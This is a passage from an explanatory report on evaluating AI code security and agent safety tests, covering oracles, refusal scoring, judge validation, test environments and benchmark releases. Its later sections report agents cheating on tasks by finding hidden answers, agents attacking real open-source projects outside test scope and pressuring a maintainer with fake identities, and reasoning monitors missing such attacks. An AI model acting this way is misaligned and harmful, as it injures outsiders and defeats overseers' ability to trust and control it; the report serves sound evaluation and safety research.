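That recall figure probably doesn't carry over to other benchmarks. Bhatt and colleagues built their test cases by running the same detector over open-source code and turning what it found into prompts, so the tests lean towards flaws that the detector's rules already describe. Siddiq and Santos, by contrast, drew theirs from several catalogues. The detector's verdicts were also unstable. Bhatt and colleagues designed it to cope with incomplete code, but Peng and colleagues found that it flagged only 562 of 1,916 supposedly vulnerable samples in the benchmark, which they attribute to syntax errors and missing dependencies in the snippets.

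### Why security has to be scored together with function

The easiest way to secure the log function is to delete the line that writes to the log. Attackers then can't forge an entry and analysers will report no weakness, so an oracle that checks only for weaknesses will pass the function even though it no longer logs anything.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated three methods meant to make models write safer code. SVEN steers a model with learned vectors placed before the prompt, and SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on security examples. PromSec has a model write code, runs an analyser on it, repairs what the analyser finds and derives a better prompt from the repair. It repeats this until the analyser finds nothing or it reaches a limit. Earlier evaluations of such methods often measured security on one dataset and function on another.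 Tessa and colleagues applied four oracles to the same outputs. One of the four was CodeSecEval's tests, which check both function and security.

| Method | Secure by CodeQL 2.15.4 | Secure by Bandit 1.8.6 | Secure by GPT-4o | Passed the tests | Did not run properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

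The percentages for SafeCoder are out of 670 expected outputs, 10 for each of 67 prompts, so 3.0% is only about 20 programs. About a quarter of the expected outputs never appeared.

Tessa and colleagues describe the gap between 64.8% and 3.0% as a 21.6-fold overestimate of security by CodeQL. That is a little unfair, because CodeQL can only report whether it found a known pattern, while the tests also required working code. The comparison also lacks figures for the untuned models. SafeCoder was run on CodeLlama-7B, a small 2023 model that might have failed many of these tasks anyway. The paper's figures for outputs that satisfied all four oracles at once are best ignored, because it reports 10.2% for SafeCoder, which is impossible if only 3.0% passed the tests.

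The researchers also altered the prompts. In one attack they reversed the security advice in comments, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". SafeCoder's security rate on its original CodeQL benchmark fell from 89.0% to 80.6%, and SVEN's fell by 13 points from 93.7%. One could object that a model that follows such a comment is doing what it was told. Rewriting the comments as a novice's informal questions is a fairer test, and it lowered SafeCoder's rate by 2.7 points and SVEN's by about 9.

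PromSec's Bandit score rose from 88% to 95% under the reversed-advice attack. On CodeSecEval, the same attack raised its CodeQL score from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share of outputs that passed the tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. An evaluator who used only the analyser would have concluded that the attack made PromSec slightly safer.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), Dai, Xu and Tao examined how security methods cause code to stop working, using tasks that the base models had solved. Much of the gain in security came from removing the vulnerable code or producing irrelevant text. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a milder case. On one benchmark, a method called Steering raised the share of programs judged safe from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. The share that was both safe and working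 rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, a gain about half as large as that in safety alone. Across the paper's benchmarks, gains looked much larger when measured by the absence of analyser findings, which suggests that optimising against an analyser can hide a flaw without fixing it.

### How CWEval and BaxBench join the two tests

CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, runs both tests on every program, and the security test varies with the weakness. For an algorithm that an attacker might stall, it checks whether the running time stays within a limit. For SQL injection, it checks whether the data is still intact afterwards. For out-of-bounds access in C, the evaluator compiles the program with a tool that reports invalid memory accesses.

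Each task also comes with at least two reference solutions. One passes both tests, which proves that a secure solution exists and that the security test does not fail ordinary working code. The other passes the functional test but fails the security test, which shows that the flaw is real and that the test can detect it. Checking the oracle this way takes little effort, and the same method could be used for static benchmarks.

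Peng and colleagues also kept the tasks simple and the descriptions exact, so that a model without security training should usually pass the functional test. Otherwise, an evaluator could not tell whether a program failed because the model misunderstood the task or because security training had made it overcautious. The descriptions make clear when a value comes from a user, but never mention that such values need careful handling.

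BaxBench, which Vero, Mündler and colleagues published in 2025, does something similar with whole web applications. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, giving 392 tasks in six languages. Functional tests first check whether each application does what its specification requires. The benchmark then runs exploits against the applications that pass, and Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the exploits succeed against about half of them. The order matters because an exploit also fails against a server that never started, and that failure could be mistaken for security.

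Patir and colleagues, whose paper is a systematic review with experiments of its own, therefore refuse to report a security rate on its own. They report the equivalents of func@1 and func-sec@1 alongside the share of working programs that are secure. That share can mislead too. They asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and revise its own code on CWEval:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Self-criticism |
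|---|---|---|
| Works | 84.9% | 59.7% |
| Works and is secure | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Secure, among working programs | 71.3% | 95.8% |

Self-criticism would have given users slightly fewer programs that were both secure and working, although its result in the bottom row looks excellent. In one task the model replaced an encryption mode with a better one, and the program failed because the test was still written to decrypt the old format. Whether this was a fault depends on whether other software relied on that format, and the test was written as though it did.

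### What a passed attack leaves open

A successful attack shows that the program has the weakness, at least under the conditions of the test, while a failed attack shows only that the program resisted that attack. Evaluators choose their attacks instead of drawing them at random from everything an attacker might try, so they cannot use a confidence interval to extend the result to untested inputs. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore use "secure" only to mean that a program passed the targeted tests, and they call programs that pass the functional tests "functionally plausible" instead of correct.

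A failed attack doesn't show why the program resisted it, either. Patir and colleagues had language models list the defences sufficient to stop each exploit, then judge whether each working program contained one. In 1,100 cases the exploit failed although the judges found no listed defence. Often the program had a valid defence that wasn't on the list, such as a check that an extracted file stays inside its folder. In 287 cases the judges found a listed defence but the exploit succeeded anyway. One program validated the text going into a web header by checking that it was valid UTF-8, a standard text encoding. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the check let the attack through. A judge who looks for recognised good practice would pass this program, but running the attack shows that it is vulnerable.

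Exploit tests don't fix several faults that Patir and colleagues identify across the field. Most benchmarks test isolated functions, use static rules to look for one weakness at a time, and concentrate on Python and a few weaknesses. In larger projects, the defence may be in a different file from the vulnerable line, so a judge that reads only one file can miss the defence. A "fail" can mean that the model lacked knowledge of the right practice, failed to recognise that it applied, or applied it and broke the program, and a developer would fix each of these problems differently.

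### Scoring refusals

For requests to help with cyberattacks, the verdict concerns whether an answer would help an attacker. CyberSecEval has 1,000 such prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. The model under test answers each prompt three times, and the scoring works as follows:

1. A pattern matcher searches the answer for the wording of a refusal. If it finds any, the answer counts as a refusal.
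2. Otherwise, one model (Llama-70b-chat) spells out what the answer could mean for an attack.
3. A second model (CodeLlama-13b) reads the answer and this commentary, and decides whether the answer is malicious or benign.
4. The final score is the number of malicious answers divided by the number of all answers.

This procedure has no category for partial compliance. An answer that begins with an apology and then supplies most of the script could stop at step 1 and count as a refusal. An answer that withholds the script but explains how to write it must receive one of two verdicts at step 3. Bhatt and colleagues say that a helpful answer must contribute "significantly" to the task, so the judge has to decide how much help is significant. Code that doesn't work can count as benign, so a low score may reflect a model's caution or its inability to write working code.

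An evaluator can record separately whether the model refused, how much of the request it fulfilled, and whether the code works. If fulfillment is graded as none, partial or full, the report should give the count for each grade, because an average of one half could mean that every answer was partial, or that half were complete and the other half fulfilled none of the request.

CyberSecEval counts any helpful answer as a failure, whoever might be asking, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This is a problem for dual-use requests. One prompt, for example, asks for a script that scans a network for vulnerable services, which administrators also need. Bhatt and colleagues found that models complied more readily with ambiguous requests, such as finding machines on a network, than with requests to evade detection, although one sentence in their list of findings says the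 opposite. A sensible developer may well want models to comply more readily with the ambiguous requests.

An evaluator needs both attack prompts and prompts that resemble attacks but are plainly harmless, and has to count refusals of the harmless ones as errors. The rate of these refusals should appear beside the rate of unsafe responses to attacks, because a developer can always lower one by raising the other. For ambiguous requests, the evaluator has to write down beforehand which answers are acceptable.

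### Checking a model judge against people

Most refusal tests and many code reviews are too large for people to score, so the automated judge that scores them needs its own evaluation. Bhatt and colleagues read 465 randomly chosen answers and found that their automated pipeline detected helpful ones with 94% precision and 84% recall. Patir and colleagues report more figures for theirs, and a reader could easily pick the wrong one.

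They used two judges, GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku, with a further call to GPT-5-nano to settle disagreements. The two judges gave the same label 80.5% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Their κ was 0.588, which implies a pₑ of about 53%. Both judges are models and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

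To measure the judges' correctness, a person labelled 100 programs from the same material the judges received. When the combined judges marked a program as following a given security practice, the person agreed 79.8% of the time (precision). The combined judges also found 88.8% of the cases in which the person saw the practice (recall). Combining the judges improved on the 69.0% precision of GPT-5-nano alone and the 70.0% recall of Claude Haiku alone.

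The sample had 25 programs from each of four outcome groups, although these groups differ greatly in size. A balanced sample includes enough examples of the rare outcomes, but its raw accuracy doesn't apply to the full dataset. Patir and colleagues therefore weighted the groups by their true sizes and found an accuracy of 82.3% for the overall verdict on each program. This figure is still rough because the sample had only 100 programs. For another check on a sample of that size, they report a rate of 87.0%, with a 95% interval of 79.0% to 92.2%.

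Their check lacks a second person labelling the same programs. If two experts agree with each other only 82% of the time, a judge that agrees with one of them 82% of the time is doing about as well as an expert could, but if they agree 98% of the time, the same judge is poor. A report on a judge should therefore give the agreement between people, the agreement between judge and people, and the full count of correct and incorrect verdicts for each label. Accuracy alone is not enough, because if 95% of programs are insecure, a judge that always answers "insecure" is 95% accurate and has a κ of zero.

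The labelled programs also have to be new to the judge's designers, since a prompt tuned on the same examples will appear more accurate than it is. The programs should include outputs from every model in the comparison. A judge that misses a fifth of all flaws may still rank the models correctly, but not if most of the missed flaws are in one model's outputs.

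## Test environments for coding agents

A test environment's memory limit can decide which of two models scores higher. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing several large Python packages for data analysis. This works if the machine has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the installation uses up the memory and the system shuts the agent down before it starts on the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory.

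An agent's score depends on the model, the harness and the environment, which is everything the agent's commands can reach. Terminal-Bench publishes scores for pairs of a model and an agent tool, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, because, as Epoch AI explains, the choice of tool can change performance.

### What another team has to recreate

Each Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a test script and a Docker environment. Docker runs programs in containers, which are partly isolated from the rest of the machine, and starts each container from a saved template called an image. The image contains only part of what another team needs to reproduce an evaluation.

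| Element | What to record | How it can change a safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The exact image, not just its name | The same name can later point to a different image |
| Package versions | Every version, and where it came from | An attack may work on one version and fail on the next |
| Processor and memory | The guaranteed amount and the limit at which the system kills the container | A crash can pass for an agent that was unable to do harm |
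| Time and tokens | The limits, and what happens when a run reaches them | The run may end before the agent gets to the harmful step |
| Tools | Every command, browser or service on offer | An agent can't misuse a tool that it doesn't have |
| Permissions | The account's rights, its credentials and the stated scope | A command that fails for an ordinary user may wipe an administrator's disk |
| Network | Which addresses the agent can reach, and whether they are real | An open connection exposes outsiders, and live websites change |
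| Safeguards | Which classifiers and monitors were on | A result without them describes the model, not the product that customers use |

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including overspecified instructions, tests that check too little, and environments that drift as outside software changes after release. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their order (a rank correlation of 0.958). The original tasks may therefore be good enough for ranking agents, but a broken task can keep a model's score below the threshold at which its developer has promised to add safeguards.

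Token budgets matter for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in a summary of its work that raising the usual caps on computation changes agents' measured capability and even how fast the frontier appears to move. In a later AISI test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run and used 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours in its median run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A team that stopped each run at 10 million tokens would probably have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

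### How much the infrastructure changes a score

Anthropic began its measurements because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing when containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends processor capacity and memory for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated those amounts as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so it killed any container that exceeded them even briefly. The leaderboard's host allowed short overruns.

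Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no cap at all. It gives these figures for three of them:

| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | n/a |
| 3x | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

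Up to 3x, the extra memory prevented crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that gain. Agents were also solving tasks in ways that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites, so the test had become easier.

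The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems with 10 runs each, and providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction across several Claude models but varied in size. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. The post doesn't name the model used in the main experiment, so an outside team could repeat the design but not the exact measurement.

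Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed resources and the kill limit separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points until the configurations match. That margin is in addition to the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Terminal-Bench has since adopted the method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that don't affect the scores. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the token limit.

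These errors make a model look slightly worse than it is on a programming benchmark, but safer than it is in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a crashed container and a refusal both count as failed attacks unless the evaluator records them separately. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 Zero Energy runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. AISI recorded the interrupted run separately. Counting it as a failure would have lowered the success rate from 100% to 92%.

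Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers were busier at some hours, although they haven't measured this. Outside evaluators usually can't reserve hardware for their tests as a developer can, so Anthropic suggests running a public benchmark at several times on several days.

### Running risky code in a container

An agent may report that it deleted a file when it did nothing, or delete one without mentioning it. To find out what happened, an evaluator has to let the agent act on a disposable machine and then inspect that machine. *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark by Guo, Liu and colleagues, uses Docker containers for this.

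RedCode-Exec, the larger part of RedCode, has 4,050 prompts that ask an agent to run something risky. The researchers collected risky scenarios from existing benchmarks and the CWE catalogue, wrote an initial set of Python snippets by hand, and expanded it with help from an AI system and human checks. Language models then translated the snippets into Bash, the usual command language on Linux, and into detailed and summarised descriptions in plain English. The agent works inside a container, and prepared scripts evaluate the result. For instance, if a prompt asks the agent to delete a protected file, a script can check whether the file is still there.

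With the prompts, environments and scripts, another team can put a new agent through the same test and judge it by the same criteria. The team can also compare how an agent responds to Python code and to an English description of the same act. But the 4,050 prompts are variations on a smaller number of cases, so any confidence intervals should be clustered by case.

The other part, RedCode-Gen, is harder to repeat. It has 160 prompts based on categories of malware. Evaluators judge the resulting code with language models and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Antivirus vendors update their products constantly, so the same file may get a different verdict a year later. Others could check the scores only if the team had saved VirusTotal's original responses.

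Both parts test what an agent does when a prompt asks for something dangerous, but not whether it would take a dangerous step unprompted during a legitimate task.

### How to score an agent that cheats

Agents sometimes use the environment to get a result without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task, the model found hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR counts such behaviour as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

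METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. To find it, evaluators measure how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not indicate how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

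| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed. Counting it as success credits the model with abilities it never showed. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that were most informative for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

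All three are estimates of capability, and METR says that its testing concentrated on capability rather than alignment. The cheating is evidence about the model's conduct, but METR believes that the harness's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. Cheating is unlikely to be confined to one benchmark, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A report on an agent should therefore define cheating, explain how the evaluators looked for it, and give the score under each rule.

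### What has to accompany AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026), published by AISI in September 2026, describes a test designed to measure misconduct. The researchers gave models difficult cybersecurity exercises that allowed attacks only on certain networks. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. The researchers counted how often a model went outside the exercise and attacked an open-source project by submitting malicious code, to get the code to the target.

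The share of runs with a completed attack was 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.5 never completed one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The gap between the first two is too large to put down to sampling. Even if all five runs of each of the 100 scenarios had always agreed, the 95% interval around 29.2% would be only about ±9 points. To interpret the percentage itself, a reader needs to know the following conditions:

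- The whole environment was a simulation. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the response to every command, and nothing reached a real system.
- AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity.
- AISI tested the model before its public release, mostly at its highest reasoning effort.
- A language model had written the scenarios, with guidance on which kinds of situation were likely to provoke the behaviour.
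- Each run could last up to 200 turns, and most began with a summary of earlier failed work. Some ended while the model was still at an early stage of an attack, so a higher limit might have produced a higher rate.

This makes 29.2% a rate for difficult, provocative situations without safeguards. It doesn't tell us how often the released product would attack anyone.

Small changes to the set-up had a large effect. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks by GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The model asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, and each time the harness replied automatically that it should proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model took that as permission.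 Souly and colleagues point out that many agent evaluations use automated replies like this one. A human operator who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, but we can't tell from this test how many.

A model may also detect that its environment is a simulation and act differently. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model tools to avoid obvious errors, such as incorrect file hashes, and let it go back and correct mistakes. They still think that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of the attacks. This worry is reasonable, because an agent has less reason to avoid harmful actions if it believes they don't affect real people.

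A different set-up can also reverse the ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the most serious kind of misaligned behaviour OpenAI flagged in simulated coding work was about half as common in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because ordinary coding work rarely combines an almost impossible task with an open internet connection, so a model could behave better in ordinary work and worse under those conditions. After publication, OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

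Zero Energy needs a similar list. Both Astra models took over the simulated network in every completed run, but Help Net Security reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were there to respond, and AISI had disabled some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the virtual machines. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI disclosed the error and plans to correct it, so the corrected version will be a different and probably harder test.

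### When tests reached real organisations

In 2026 several evaluations affected people who had no part in them. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets, disclosed a breach by AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. The same month, Anthropic reported that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation during testing. Help Net Security attributes this to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In early August, AISI and a private testing firm reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

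According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 such actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

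The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The open connection endangered outsiders and also made the measurements less reliable, because one run could change the conditions of the next.

AISI identified several faults in its own set-up. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone or not to use the internet for attacks. AISI also had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, and it learned of the problem when its general security systems detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising",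 given that the agents had no network restrictions and AISI had turned off the classifiers.

Clearer instructions would not have been enough, though Willison is right about the set-up. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. They summarised the record of the original run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue from there. It continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Instructions normally appear in the prompt rather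 than in such a summary, and might have more effect there.

Containment is therefore the evaluator's responsibility, because the maintainer never agreed to take part and only the evaluator could decide what the agents could reach. An agent without internet access may be weaker than a real attacker, so a closed test could underestimate the danger. An evaluator can reduce that problem by supplying copies of the tools and packages an agent is likely to need, which also lets the next team work with the same files. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it hardly needed the open connection.

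AISI informed GitHub, the project's host, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It also shared transcripts with METR for an independent review. AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, as Mathur reports. In August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model's reasoning across all its agentic uses, and said it would recommend security controls to outside testers.

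Unlike network restrictions, monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled when that reasoning is mistaken. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor evidence, that its targets were part of the exercise. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in the company's own incident, because the mistaken reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

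## Releasing evaluation setups to the public

Another team can rebuild a test environment or recheck a verdict only if it can get the files. Evaluators often publish some of them and keep the rest private, which limits the questions an outsider can answer.

### What a complete release contains

| Item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tasks | See whether they test what the study claims to test, and find broken ones |
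| Prompts | Read the exact words the model received, including any system prompt or security reminder |
| Harness | See how the software handled retries, timeouts and malformed answers |
| Pinned environment | Run the same code with the same package versions and limits |
| Oracle | Try it on programs already known to be safe or unsafe |
| Raw outputs | Score the original programs again, even after the developer has withdrawn the model |
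| Per-item verdicts | Find the tasks that drive the score, dispute single verdicts, cluster the results differently |
| Analysis scripts | Confirm that the verdicts add up to the published figures |
| Licence | Copy, correct and republish the materials legally |
| Permanent archive | Get the files that the study used, rather than whatever the project's page holds today |

Some of these items are far more useful together. For example, others can rescore the raw outputs only if the oracle is released with them. The licence is easy to forget because its absence causes no trouble until somebody wants to publish a corrected version of the tasks.

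### DualGauge as a worked case

*DUALGAUGE* (Pathak, Barua and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with nearly everything in the table. The system, DualGauge, tests whether a program written from a plain-English description both works and resists attack. Its benchmark has 307 tasks, each with its own functional and security tests. One task is to write a function that reads a YAML file from a given folder. The functional tests use valid files and a missing one. The security tests use a file that runs code when loaded, a path that leads out of the folder to the system's password file, and a file that expands until it uses up the machine's resources.

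An evaluation has four phases:

1. The model writes a program for each task in Python, C++ or JavaScript.
2. An agent running on GPT-5 nano works out how to start the program, writes a script to launch it and installs missing packages in a Docker container. Once one test runs properly, the script runs the others.
3. For functional tests, software first looks for an exact match with the expected output. For security tests, GPT-5 nano reads the program, its output and a trace of the lines that ran, then decides whether the program passed.
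4. A script combines the verdicts into scores.

The release includes the tasks, the code for all four phases, the prompt templates, 21,910 execution records and as many evaluation records, with 269,979 verdicts on individual tests. Anyone can recompute the published tables from these records by running the fourth phase, which needs no access to a model.

Checking the paper against its released records is worthwhile because its figures don't all agree. In their main results, Pathak and colleagues report that 4.5% of the Python programs written by Codestral, an open-weight coding model, passed every functional and security test, but they give the share as 3.7% beside its confidence interval. Some records also appear to be missing. The study covers 73 configurations, each a model or agent paired with a language. At 307 records per configuration, there should be 22,411 records, but the release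 contains 501 fewer. An outsider can look up which ones are missing and whether they belong mostly to a few models, which could distort a comparison.

More seriously, the released prompts conflict with how Pathak and colleagues explain their security tests. They say that any program that prevents the attack's effect should pass, but the printed instructions for the judge are to fail a program that lacks a security control even if the attack fails. For example, a program that doesn't check file paths but happens to crash before opening the password file would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Readers who had only the paper's explanation would misunderstand the verdicts in such cases.

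To check the judge, people labelled 307 of its verdicts (coincidentally also the number of tasks). The judge got 36 wrong, passing 16 programs that it should have failed and failing 20 that it should have passed. The release includes these labels, so another team can test a newer judge on the same cases. Some weaknesses have few labelled cases. SQL injection has only five, and the reported precision and recall imply that the judge passed all five programs while people passed only three. A team that cares about SQL injection should label more programs before relying on the judge's verdicts about it.

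The environment is the hardest part to repeat exactly. An agent repairs each container as it goes, so two runs of the same program could end up with different packages. The released environment also differs from the one used to produce the published scores. When Pathak and colleagues read 120 failed C++ programs, they found that 22 had failed only because the environment lacked a library. They added the missing libraries to the released version, so a faithful rerun should produce somewhat higher functional scores in C++.

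Pathak and colleagues keep the code on GitHub, where they can revise it, and the dataset on Zenodo, an archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. Their list of contents doesn't include a licence. They do report costs, which few teams do, so another team can tell in advance whether it can afford a rerun. Running and judging the programs for one configuration took about 50 minutes with 50 parallel workers and cost about $6.24 on average, or roughly $400 for the 64 configurations without agents.

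### Changing a benchmark after publication

Maintainers have to correct a public benchmark when users find mistakes, but each correction makes older scores harder to compare with new ones. SecurityEval is an example of how to handle this problem and of what can still go wrong. Siddiq and Santos used its 130 prompts to compare CodeQL with manual review.

The README (introductory file) for the SecurityEval code repository, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *securityeval*, describes how the maintainers revised the dataset. They fixed typing errors in the prompts and removed material that deliberately asked for vulnerable code. Such requests don't belong in a test of code written for well-meaning users. The new version has 121 prompts covering 69 weaknesses. The maintainers left the old results for Copilot and InCoder unchanged and kept the old dataset available as version 1.0.

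That was the right decision, since the old results describe the old prompts. But readers can't compare Copilot's published rate of 73.84% (96 of 130 programs, by manual inspection) with a new model's score on the 121 prompts. If the revision only removed nine prompts, Copilot's rate on the remaining 121 would be between about 72% (87/121), if it had written vulnerable code for all nine, and about 79% (96/121), if it had done so for none. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because models tend to write vulnerable code when a prompt asks for it. The repository includes Copilot's programs and the manual verdicts, so anyone can calculate the exact rate for the prompts whose wording didn't change.

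The repository also makes it easy to cite the wrong version. The main data file holds the new prompts, but the citation file still gives version 1.0.0 and the abstract still mentions 130 samples.

DualGauge's benchmark has grown from 154 tasks in an early version of the paper to 307 now, under the same name, so a score such as "14.8% on DualGauge" is ambiguous without a version number. Maintainers should number every release, list what changed, keep the old files and say which results belong to which release. If the saved outputs still apply, they can also rescore the old models on the new version, which takes little effort and saves readers from guessing how those models would score.

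### The audit of EVMbench

The best reason to release everything is that outsiders can find a study's mistakes without asking permission. Full release also saves work. Pathak and colleagues adapted their tasks from SecurityEval, CyberSecEval and a third public benchmark, and each task in their release has an identifier for its source record.

Outside reviewers can quickly find problems in a public benchmark, as they did with EVMbench. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published it on 18 February 2026 to test whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. Less than two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a review of the dataset. It concluded that at least four vulnerabilities that the benchmark counts as valid and highly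 severe can't be exploited.

One of the four involves a contract that subtracts a payment from a deposit. According to the benchmark's entry, an attacker can make the result fall below zero and drain the deposit. In old versions of Solidity, the language the contract is written in, such a subtraction would wrap around to a very large positive number. Since version 0.8, Solidity has cancelled the transaction instead, and this contract requires version 0.8.20 or later.

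The other three have similar faults, in OpenZeppelin's analysis:

- A trader supposedly gets two refunds by cancelling one order twice. But cancelling an order erases the name of the trader who placed it, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one.
- An attacker supposedly reuses a signed payment voucher on another network. But the signature covers the identity of the network, so it is invalid anywhere else.
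- An attacker supposedly withdraws from a pool again while a withdrawal is still in progress. But every nested withdrawal still reduces the attacker's balance, and if the total exceeds that balance, the contract reverses all of them.

An agent would lose marks for correctly ignoring these four "vulnerabilities" and gain them for repeating the mistaken reports. OpenZeppelin counts 120 vulnerabilities in the dataset, so if each has equal weight, the four are worth about 3.3 percentage points. OpenZeppelin argues that this is enough to reorder a leaderboard. It didn't rescore any agents to show this, but 3.3 points could easily separate neighbours in a ranking. Its researchers reviewed only part of the dataset, so there may be more invalid entries.

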